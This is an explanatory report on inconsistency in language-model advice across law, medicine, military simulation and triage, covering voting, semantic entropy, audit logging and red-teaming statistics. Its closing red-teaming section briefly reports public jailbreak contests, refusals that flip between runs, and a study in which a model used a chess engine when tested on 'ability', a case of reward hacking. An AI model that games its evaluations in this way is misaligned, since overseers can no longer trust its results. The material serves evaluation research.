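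When asked the same questions repeatedly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners on 10.6% of them, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The o1 model, which runs only at a temperature of 1, was inconsistent on 28% of a subset of 50 questions. Although o1 sampled its words randomly, it was probably more consistent than GPT-4o at a temperature of zero, perhaps because its longer reasoning tended to reach the same conclusion.

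A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had favoured opposite parties. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them, and the answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. One case about advertising depended on whether a restriction on speech was broader than necessary, which could reasonably be argued either way. Across the cases, the models agreed with the real court only 46% to 54% of the time. That isn't surprising, since the cases had divided the judges, and it would be hard to justify calling either answer an error.

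Litigants might still object to an outcome that depends on chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a judge in Virginia who lost his post after deciding a custody dispute by tossing a coin. Yet a system that always gave the same answer to these questions would hide how close the questions are. A lawyer who saw one well-argued answer might advise a client to go to trial, but might recommend a settlement after seeing good answers for both sides.

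However, inconsistency is a poor measure of how close a legal question is. If close questions were its main cause, all three models should have been unstable on the same ones. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance if the models' instability were independent. Correlations between the models' stability ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. A lawyer can therefore infer little from one model's steady answer about whether another model would also be stable or a judge would find the question easy.

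These figures are for models from 2024. Newer models still reverse their answers on some tasks, as GPT-5.2 did on 10 of 50 triage notes and GPT-5.4-mini did on the depression questionnaires. Those tasks are too different from appeals cases to show whether legal advice has become more consistent.

Military planning adds a further difficulty, because a recommendation can't be reduced to one of two parties. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait. For each model they ran 20 simulations, took 20 responses in each at a temperature of 1, and compared all 190 pairs. Their measure is

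inconsistency = average of (1 − BERTScore) over all pairs

BERTScore represents each token as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, matches each token with the most similar one in the other text, and combines the similarities into one score. Identical texts have an inconsistency of 0, and unrelated texts have an inconsistency of about 1. To calibrate the measure, the researchers altered answers to general questions. Average inconsistency was 0.08 when they substituted synonyms, 0.17 when they rearranged the sentences, and 0.37 when they changed the meaning. They treated 0.25 or more as a sign that two responses differed in meaning.

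By this standard, all five models gave recommendations that differed in meaning. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most. When the researchers read the responses, they found courses of action that had little or nothing in common. The models became more consistent when the researchers gave them a fixed first recommendation and asked what to do next, which suggests that a shared starting point narrows later choices.

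The score doesn't measure how dangerous a difference is. Two plans that use different diplomatic channels might score the same as two plans that differ over whether to open fire. Variation can be useful in planning, since a staff officer who reads 20 proposals may find an option that nobody had considered. It becomes a problem when the officer reads one proposal and assumes that the model would always give it. All five models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the same method would work on current models.

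### Rewording the question

Greedy decoding does not stop advice from changing when someone words the question differently. Ashrafi and Daneshjou gave three models their cancer cases at a temperature of zero, in three wordings that carried the same information. GPT-4o endorsed the drug in 54.2% of resistance cases with one wording, 61.2% with another and 51.9% with the third. That is a spread of 9.3 points, compared with 1.0 point across the three random runs with a single wording. The spreads were 5.2 and 2.9 points for GPT-4.1, and 5.1 and 1.9 points for GPT-4o mini.

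This comparison uses averages, which make random sampling look less disruptive than it may be for individual patients. Random draws for different patients are independent, so their effects largely cancel out in the average, while a new wording can shift the average by pushing many patients' answers in the same direction. GPT-4o's verdict varied on nearly a quarter of cases across the random runs, so sampling may matter as much as wording to an individual patient. To find out, researchers would have to count how many patients' verdicts change with each wording.

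Shrivastava and colleagues compared individual responses instead of averages. They reworded the crisis scenario without changing its meaning and ran the models at a temperature of zero. For most of the models, the rewording could produce more inconsistency than random sampling did. A commander who chose a deterministic model to avoid arbitrary advice would still get advice that depended on how an officer phrased the briefing. This inconsistency would also be harder to notice than the kind random sampling produces, because repeating the same briefing would give much the same answer.

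Other changes to a prompt add instructions or examples, so a different answer isn't necessarily a fault. In Yang and colleagues' study, Gemini's score rose from 0.514 with a plain statement of the rules to 0.730 when the prompt included four worked examples. (The score, called macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to students above and below the cut-off.) *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies that mostly compared AI recommendations for cancer patients with those of specialist panels. It concluded that how researchers queried a model mattered as much as which model they chose, and that structured prompts and treatment guidelines improved the results. A hospital can gain more from a better prompt than from a lower temperature, but it then has to test the new prompt as if it were a new system.

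A false sentence in the prompt can have a much larger effect than paraphrasing or sampling. Ashrafi and Daneshjou first asked models, in a separate request, whether a mutation caused resistance. When a model correctly said yes, they asked it for a recommendation and told it that it had concluded the opposite. GPT-4o's endorsement rate rose from 60.5% to 95.2%. Claude Opus 5 was much less easily misled. Its rate rose from 9.9% to 17.6%, a change small enough to be due to chance. In a hospital, an error in copying notes from an earlier conversation could have the same effect. Running the model at temperature zero would then make the resulting mistake more repeatable.

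Changing a prompt's wording or format doesn't always matter, and the effect may depend on what changes. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) gave models the same instructions as a paragraph, as bullet points and as a mixture of the two, and the clinical results were similar. Ashrafi and Daneshjou found that a general instruction to consider the evidence moved endorsements by less than one point on average.

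A study of a less serious subject shows that models' average answers can be repeatable and still depend on how a question is asked. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) asked seven models to rate humans and AI systems on eight qualities, such as creativity and trustworthiness, at a temperature of 0.7. Despite this random sampling, the same models on a different server three months later reproduced the pattern of average ratings with a correlation of 0.98. But when Tian asked them in English to rate humans and AI systems together with four other things, instead of separately, the advantage they had given humans in creativity, one of the study's main findings, was no longer distinguishable from zero.

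A hospital testing a triage system could run one note a hundred times, which would give a precise error rate for that note as written. It could instead write the note ten ways and run each version ten times. The error rate for each version would be rougher, but the hospital would also learn whether the advice depends on the nurse's phrasing. Nurses don't all write alike, so the second test is closer to what callers will experience.

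### Models and human professionals

Human advice also varies, so a model that gives inconsistent advice might still be steadier than the people it assists. Avnat and colleagues compared models with 137 primary-care doctors who had answered a survey in 2017. The doctors considered two patients with several health risks and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to discuss each of 12 or 13 preventive services, such as cancer screening or help with diet. The researchers gave the same survey 137 times to each of seven models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, at their default settings. Each time, the model played a doctor of a different age, sex, experience and type of practice.

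| Patient and visit | Typical standard deviation of doctors' ratings | Typical standard deviation of models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First patient, 40-minute visit | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| First patient, five minutes for prevention | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Second patient, 40-minute visit | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Second patient, five minutes for prevention | 1.33 | 0.53 |

The doctors' ratings varied about twice as much as the models' in the long visits and two and a half times as much in the short ones. For a patient who could end up with any of these doctors, which one they get is largely luck, and asking one of the models would make luck matter less.

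The doctors' figures come from 137 different people who each answered once, while a model's figures come from one system playing 137 roles, so the comparison doesn't show that a model is more consistent than a doctor. One doctor might give nearly the same ratings twice. A fair test would give the same doctor the same case again after enough time to forget it, and compare the change in ratings with the variation across repeated runs of one model. The legal study has the same limitation. Judges disagreed with each other in all 500 cases, but no judge was asked to decide a case twice.

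In the NHS study, a single clinician judged all the patients, so the study had no second opinion to compare with the system's variation. The researchers had first tried to take the correct answers from the health records, but found them unusable. Doctors changed a patient's medicines within three months after 30.8% of the reviews that recorded a problem and 30.2% of those that recorded none. Without a reliable record of what doctors decided and why, a hospital can't tell whether an AI system is less consistent than its existing reviews.

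Avnat and colleagues also found a drawback to the models' greater agreement. In the short visits, doctors were divided over several lifestyle topics, such as diet and exercise. On average, 38% said they were likely to raise these topics, compared with 8.8% of the simulated doctors. If those figures apply to independent conversations, a patient who sees two doctors has a 62% chance of hearing about a given topic from at least one of them, compared with 17% for a patient who consults two simulated doctors. In three of the four scenarios, however, four of the seven models chose services that would add more years of life per service than the doctors' choices, partly because they chose fewer. But lifestyle advice can add years of life too, and a patient who relied on the models would have been less likely to hear it, even after asking again.

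## Experiments on voting and on disagreement as a warning to reviewers

Asking a model again costs much less than finding a second doctor, so a reviewer can easily collect several answers to every case. The reviewer can then follow the most common answer, which is self-consistency, or treat disagreement as a reason to look more closely. Self-consistency takes five steps:

1. Write a prompt that asks the model to work through the case and finish with an answer in a fixed form, such as one of five bands of urgency.
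2. Send the prompt n times as separate requests, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
3. Take the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning.
4. Treat equivalent answers as one, so that "5 mg" and "5 milligrams" count together.
5. Return the answer with the most votes, using a rule fixed in advance to settle ties.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. PaLM 540B, a large Google model from 2022, solved 56.5% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems with a single greedy answer and 74.4% with self-consistency. Arithmetic suits voting because there are many ways to get a sum wrong, so wrong answers seldom coincide. They are more likely to coincide in a triage model that chooses among five urgency bands, because only four wrong answers are possible.

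It is tempting to read the winning answer's share of the votes as the probability that it is right. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, worked out how far off this can be. If a model gives a certain answer with probability p, the expected squared error of its vote share is

p(1 − p) / n + (p − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 70% of the time. With ten samples, the first term is 0.021 and the second is 0.49. With 40 samples, the first falls to about 0.005, but the second is still 0.49. More samples give a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer, but they can't correct that tendency.

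### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Software can count votes for a number or a band of urgency, but most advice comes in sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure for this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A language model compares the sampled answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

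H = −Σ f ln f

where f is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups. (This is the simplest version, which relies only on counts.) Suppose that seven of ten answers send a caller to the emergency department, two recommend an appointment and one recommends rest at home. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy |
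|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| All different | 2.30 |

An even split between two answers scores lower than the 7–2–1 split, even though chance would decide a vote between them. A hospital that sent only the cases with the highest entropy to a nurse might therefore miss some of its closest votes. Entropy also doesn't measure how dangerous a disagreement is. Nine answers for rest at home and one for an ambulance score 0.33, and so do nine for an ambulance and one for the emergency department, although the first disagreement is far more dangerous. The score also depends on how the answers are grouped, and if they are grouped by drug, "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" count as agreement.

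Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Researchers often measure a warning signal by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues took 15 samples per question and found that semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.46 on errors where all the samples gave the same wrong answer. The definition of these repeated errors almost guarantees a low score, because 15 answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Overseers therefore need to know how common such errors are, and GPT-5.2 made them on 12 of 50 triage notes.

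### Why reasoning makes wrong answers agree

Reasoning models also differ from older ones in their training and size, so it is hard to tell how the reasoning itself affects their errors. Althoubi avoided this problem with Qwen3, an open-weight model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The experiment tested two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes and four other models. Each of these eight setups answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general knowledge problems eight times at a temperature of 0.6, for a total of 74,944 answers.

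The main measure was the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem, n_a is the number that give the particular wrong answer a, and the sum is over the distinct wrong answers. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right three times. If only two of the five wrong answers are the same, C is 2/20, or 0.1, and the right answer wins by three votes to two. If four of the five are the same, C is 12/20, or 0.6, and that wrong answer wins by four votes to three, even though the model is just as accurate as before.

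| Benchmark, Qwen3-32B | Form of answer | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME | Open | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| AMC | Open | 0.594 | 0.163 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Four options | 0.744 | 0.609 |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | 0.771 | 0.590 |

In all ten comparisons with the smaller Qwen3-8B, wrong answers also coincided more often when reasoning was on. This may be because the model solves the easier problems when it reasons, which leaves only the ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. One comparison had too few such problems to use, and in the other nine, wrong answers again coincided more often when reasoning was on.

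Switching reasoning off would still be a bad way to make errors easier to notice, because the models would make many more errors. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half of the eight answers were right on 36.9% of problems without reasoning and 13.6% with it. Across all the models, the vote still found the right answer on 9.8% of these problems with reasoning and 14.4% without, although the difference could be due to chance. A hospital that moves to a reasoning model can expect fewer wrong answers, but disagreement will probably reveal a smaller share of those that remain.

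Agreement is still useful for ranking cases by risk. With reasoning on, its AUROC was 0.81 for Qwen3-8B and 0.83 for Qwen3-32B on four of the benchmarks combined. But that doesn't make a unanimous answer safe. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is rough, because the data came from students' separate runs and nobody recorded which version of the model each used.

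An operator could give more weight to answers in which the model seems more confident, instead of counting every vote equally. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing this, using signals such as the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the response and the number of words like "maybe". None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of those cases.

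Zhou and colleagues got better results from a method that adds up the model's probabilities for the distinct lines of reasoning behind each answer and discards the least probable ones. On four sets of mathematics problems, it matched self-consistency with at most half as many samples. This doesn't necessarily contradict Althoubi's result, since Althoubi tested weighting votes but not discarding them, and always used eight samples. Needing fewer samples is also different from correcting a mistake that the model makes most of the time. A customer can use the method only if the supplier reveals token probabilities.

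Zenn and Geiping help explain why weighting adds so little. When they compared answers to different questions, the more probable ones were usually correct more often, but probability was a poor guide to which of several answers to the same question was right. A model's probabilities may therefore help a hospital decide which patients' cases to check, but they are much less useful for choosing between two conflicting recommendations for one patient.

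### Votes across different models

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested whether a vote across several models does better, using 15 models and 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree a third of the time. But such a high figure suggests that many questions had one wrong option that most of the failing models chose.

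A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best, as a law firm might after running its own tests. The vote would have been a good choice for anyone else, because it beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was 0.746. It counted the weakest model, which scored 0.577, equally with the strongest, so a vote among the four models that scored above 0.85 might have done better.

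At least one model chose the right option on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 people guessing at random among four options would be expected to include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75^15). The result is therefore almost no evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively know the answers. A reviewer would need some way to identify the right answer when most models reject it, and a simple count of votes can't provide one.

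Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same options as Gemini 3.1 Pro more often than it matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same company. High accuracy explains part of this, because two models that are each right about 90% of the time must agree on at least about 80% of questions. A hospital that wants a second model as a check should compare the two models' wrong answers on its own cases rather than their overall rate of agreement.

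Unanimous failure can also reveal a fault in the question. There were five questions that all 15 models got wrong. One of these relied on a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and the right answers to two others were "both" or "none", which models tended to avoid. Only one model got another question right, and that question had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". If several models give the same answer and it differs from a hospital's answer key, someone should check the key before concluding that the models are wrong.

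### How people react when answers disagree

Disagreement is useful as a warning only if it changes what the reviewer does. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each participant answered, read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, and answered again. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany. The researchers had prepared the passages with ChatGPT, so they could control how many were right.

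They recorded how often people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer, or to its majority answer if the passages disagreed. Adding up their groups gives this pattern:

| Participant's first answer | What the AI passages stated | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | All right | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Wrong | Two of three right | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Right | All wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) |
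| Right | Two of three wrong | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed, nearly everyone followed them, including 18 of the 19 people who had initially been right. Disagreement made people less likely to follow the majority answer, but by about the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong. People became more cautious but not noticeably better at telling good advice from bad. The groups were small, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

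Some participants said they picked the passage that seemed more fluent or more logical, and others said they picked the one that matched what they already believed. One participant was confident in the wrong answer "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". A doctor reading three samples from a model could make the same mistake.

Lee and colleagues also tested how well people understood the passages. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed, but after adjusting for factors such as how many passages were right, they found that disagreement improved understanding. The benefit appeared when people read two passages, but not three. People also did worse on the main question if the first passage was wrong, so software that shows several answers should vary their order. The experiment used one trivia question and members of the public with nothing at stake,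 so professionals might react differently.

Contradictions within a single answer can have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people each answer eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. People agreed with its wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself. One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

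Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not introduced the contradictions deliberately. People may have been more likely to doubt the AI on those three questions for other reasons. Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, about seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation undermined.

In Lee and colleagues' study, links to sources worked better than disagreement because they helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Without explanations, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. People who open links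 may be more careful anyway, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the links.

Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. The participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, and one reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

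With greedy decoding, getting the same answer again would not be reassuring, because the setting itself makes the system repeat its answer. Software that uses greedy decoding should therefore tell users that asking the same question again does not test whether the answer is reliable.

### Thirty answers for a judge

Judge Kevin Newsom ran into this variation while working on *United States v. Deleon*, a robbery appeal decided in September 2024 by a US federal appeals court (Eleventh Circuit, 2024). A sentencing guideline allows a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" a victim, and Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him. Earlier rulings required a decision against Deleon, but Newsom thought they were wrong and wrote separately about the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained." Dictionaries define each word but not the phrase, so he asked ChatGPT.

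The reply matched what Newsom already thought. He didn't want to rely on it just because it agreed with him, so he asked Claude the same question twice. Claude's second reply differed slightly from its first, which unsettled him. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, in a new conversation each time, and printed all 30 replies in an appendix. The wording and examples varied, but the replies consistently described restraint by physical force, a device or a barrier. Newsom called this a "common core" and compared the variation to what one would hear from people on the street.

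His method had strengths. He ran the same number of separate queries for each model, and he let readers see every reply in the set, so anyone who disagrees with his summary can check it.

The comparison with people on the street is weaker because ten replies from Claude all come from one trained model, whereas ten people have each learned and used the language differently. The replies show what that model tends to answer, which is evidence about ordinary English only if the model reflects it well. Ten matching replies also don't rule out a less common answer. If a model gave a different definition 25% of the time, ten replies in a row would still agree about 6% of the time (0.75^10). Newsom could reasonably conclude that the models usually describe physical contact or confinement, but not that they always do.

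Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the chat window shows one answer at a time, so users don't see that another draw might differ. It also makes repeating a prompt tedious, since the user has to open a new conversation and copy each reply by hand. They recommend ChainForge, an open-source program that sends a prompt to several models many times and saves every prompt and answer in a file with the date and time.

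Nielsen and colleagues illustrate the danger with an earlier case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, in which Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping. One of them was Bard, which Google had replaced with Gemini about three months before the court published the opinion. When the researchers put Newsom's questions to Gemini, the direction of the answers changed, not just the wording. More samples from Bard could not have shown him how a different model would answer, but a dated record would at least have shown readers exactly what he had tested.

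### Asking until the preferred answer appears

Newsom asked again because he distrusted an answer that he liked. Someone with less integrity could ask again because they dislike the answer, and stop as soon as they get a better one. If a model gives the preferred answer with probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose a loan officer wants to approve a friend's application and the model recommends approval 20% of the time. Asking five times produces at least one approval 67% of the time, and asking ten times does so 89% of the time. The officer can then file only the approval, a well-argued recommendation from the bank's own system, and an auditor reading the file has no reason to suspect anything.

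People can do this without being dishonest. A doctor who feels sure of a diagnosis may assume that a conflicting answer was a glitch and try again, but accept a supportive answer at once. Over many cases, the model then seems to agree with the doctor more often than it does. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to AI mostly in hard cases, where the judges are uncertain. The model's answers may also be more divided in such cases, which would make a preferred answer easier to find. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li of a court in Shenzhen, where judges decided a case first and then prompted a model for reasons to support the decision. A model used in that way can't act as a check on the judge, whether or not its answers vary.

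Greedy decoding blocks the simplest form of this, because sending the same request again returns almost the same answer. But the officer can still reword the application, leave out a missed payment or ask for "the strongest case for approval". Rewording changes a greedy model's advice often enough to be worth trying. It is also harder for an auditor to spot than repeated requests, since each version looks like a new question.

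A log of every attempt exposes both tactics if the system writes each entry before the user sees the answer and users can't delete entries. Each entry should record the user, the time, the case number, the full prompt and the full answer. The case number matters most because it lets an auditor find reworded requests about the same applicant. An auditor who sees four refusals followed by an approval can ask the officer what changed. There may be a good explanation, such as a corrected income figure, and the prompts would show it.

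The log by itself gives a misleading estimate of how often the model approves. The officer stops at the first approval, so the last answer is always the preferred one. If q is 0.2, the share of approvals in such a log averages

−q ln q / (1 − q) = 0.40

which is twice the true rate. To find the true rate, the auditor has to run the original request a fixed number of times and count every answer. Logs also miss anything that the officer typed into a personal account on another service.

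A bank can remove much of the temptation by taking the decision to ask again away from the officer. The system could automatically draw five answers to every application, show all of them and attach them to the file. An officer who wanted to rely on the single approval would then have to do so with the four refusals on file. It is hard to know how much abuse this would prevent, because none of the studies described here measured how often professionals keep asking until they get the answer they want, though the log would also provide that figure.

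### When to send a case to a human

The same five answers can be used to decide which cases need a person. A simple rule for telephone triage would be to draw five answers with fresh random numbers, compare the recommended actions, and send the case to a nurse if any differ. The comparison should cover details that affect the patient, such as a dose or a deadline, but not the wording. A looser rule would refer only the cases that split three to two and follow the vote in the rest.

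The thousand callers from the statistical example (800 easy cases, 150 of medium difficulty and 50 hard ones) show what each version costs. If the nurses are always right, the results are:

| Rule | Expected cases sent to a nurse | Expected errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the vote of five, refer nobody | 0 | 96 |
| Refer splits of three to two | 117 | 50 |
| Refer any disagreement | 351 | 18 |

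The strict rule, which refers every disagreement, would prevent the most errors if nurses made none themselves. But it gives them three times as much work as the looser rule, and about half of the referred callers come from the easy group. If nurses are wrong on 10% of the cases they receive, the strict rule leaves about 53 errors and the looser one about 62. If they are wrong on 20%, the strict rule leaves 88 and the looser one 73. The two rules leave the same number of errors when nurses are wrong on about 14% of cases. A service should therefore measure its nurses' accuracy on disputed cases before it decides how many to send them.

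The rule should also give more weight to missed emergencies than to false alarms. If even one of five answers calls for an ambulance, a nurse should see the case immediately, whatever the other answers say. A model that detects a certain emergency only 20% of the time will detect it at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. This approach also produces more false alarms.

The clinician in the NHS study seemed to lean towards whatever answer was on the screen, so the nurse should record a judgement before seeing the model's answers. The software can then show the conflicting answers in random order, with the number of votes for each and links to the relevant guideline. Each of these measures has some support from a separate experiment, but none of the experiments tested them together. A service also has to choose its threshold again whenever it changes models. When Althoubi fitted a formula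 for predicting correctness to one family of models and applied it to another, its calibration error (the typical gap between predicted and actual accuracy) was 3.5 times that of a formula fitted to the second family.

This rule flags cases where the model's answers vary, so it misses those where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A second model might disagree with the first on some of these, but the Colombian results suggest that it will often make the same mistake.

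To find unanimous errors, a service has to check some cases on which all the answers agree. It could pick 5% of them at random and have a nurse assess each one from the original note, without seeing the model's advice. If the model consistently gives one kind of caller the wrong advice, an average of 20 such callers will have received it by the time a nurse checks one of their cases. There is a 5% chance that the number will be 59 or more, so the service should check a larger share of the calls where a mistake could kill someone.

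## Red-teaming: what a test can show about a deterministic or a random system

Checking live calls finds an error only after some callers have received it. Red-teaming is a search for harmful outputs before they reach users. Testers, who may be doctors, security specialists or other AI models, write inputs that might make the system fail, record its answers and pass the failures to engineers to fix. In telephone triage, the system might respond to a note describing a heart attack with advice to rest at home. A general assistant might give a useful answer to a dangerous request it should have refused.

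A group of testers can easily find no failures in a system that has them. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to make AI models break their rules. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the November 2026 contest drew 5.7 million attempts. Only 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had at least one success. Five participants picked at random would have had a 22% chance of finding no failure between them.

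### What a clean result proves

One test of an exactly reproducible system settles what it will do with that input and no other, while one test of a sampling system is only a single draw. As with the loan officer's repeated requests, a case that goes wrong with probability p will produce at least one failure in n runs with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is 0.0001. A tester who runs the case 300 times has about a 3% chance of seeing the failure. If 100,000 callers then produce the same note, about ten of them will get the wrong advice.

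| Runs of the same case | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% |

When all n runs pass, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p were exactly 3/n, the chance of n passes in a row would be about e^(−3), or 5%. After 300 clean runs, p could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 1,000 failures among 100,000 callers. Showing that p is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean runs, and the tester has to repeat them for the next note.

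With only a few runs, the rule is too rough, so the tester has to solve the formula exactly. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's model Astra that a test would measure "your ability" at chess and gave it access to a chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 games. Hoang then defined ability as the model's own reasoning, and Astra used the program in none of five games. The formula gives an original rate above 86% and a new rate below 45%, so the definition clearly made a difference. But a model that still used the program in a third of its games would have a 13% chance of not using it in any of the five.

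The same arithmetic applies to a deterministic system once the tester varies the input. If a hospital draws 300 notes at random from its calls, runs each once and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such calls get wrong advice, whether the system is deterministic or random. But red-teamers usually choose inputs they expect the system to fail on. They find more failures per test this way, but the failure rate they measure is a poor estimate of the rate for ordinary callers.

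### Refusals that change between runs

Safety testers usually send each dangerous request once and record whether the model refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 such requests 20 times to each of four small open-weight models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

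| Model | Requests whose label changed, five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

For a little over half of the unstable requests, the responses varied only between refusals and partial answers. If partial answers count as refusals, the average share of unstable requests over all 20 runs falls from 24.9% to 11.4%.

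In a closer study of Llama, the instability was concentrated where the rules are unclear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. By that measure, 89% of 112 requests involving copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of 15 about self-harm. A tester who looked only at the average rate of compliance would have missed this variation. Across the four models, full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the responses were less coherent, so the tester would have picked the least predictable setting as the safest.

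For Llama, a single run matched the majority label of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are slightly inflated because the single run was one of the five. Larsen recommends one run per request with greedy decoding and at least three with random sampling. That may be enough to learn what a model usually does, but red-teamers also need to know what it does occasionally. If a model complies with a dangerous request 5% of the time, its majority label will almost certainly be a refusal, and three runs will include a compliant response only 14% of the time. The four models tested are small, and larger ones may be more stable.

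### Repairing a failure and checking the repair

Testers can easily pass a deterministic system's failure to an engineer, who can reproduce it with one run and test the repair with another. With a sampling system, a stored seed can reproduce the failure but doesn't help confirm the repair. The repair changes the model's probabilities, so rerunning the old seed gives just one draw from the new system.

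Retesting a repaired deterministic system can also mislead. Suppose engineers add an instruction that "crushing chest pain" is an emergency. The original note now passes every time, but a note that mentions "a heavy weight on the chest" may still fail. In the cancer study described earlier, rewording the question changed GPT-4o's rate of unsafe endorsements by nine percentage points at temperature zero. Someone other than the engineers should therefore write new versions of the note for the retest. The testers could also sample the repaired system, even if the hospital will run it with greedy decoding. If only 55% of the samples are right, the greedy answer may well be right, but a small change in wording could probably reverse it.

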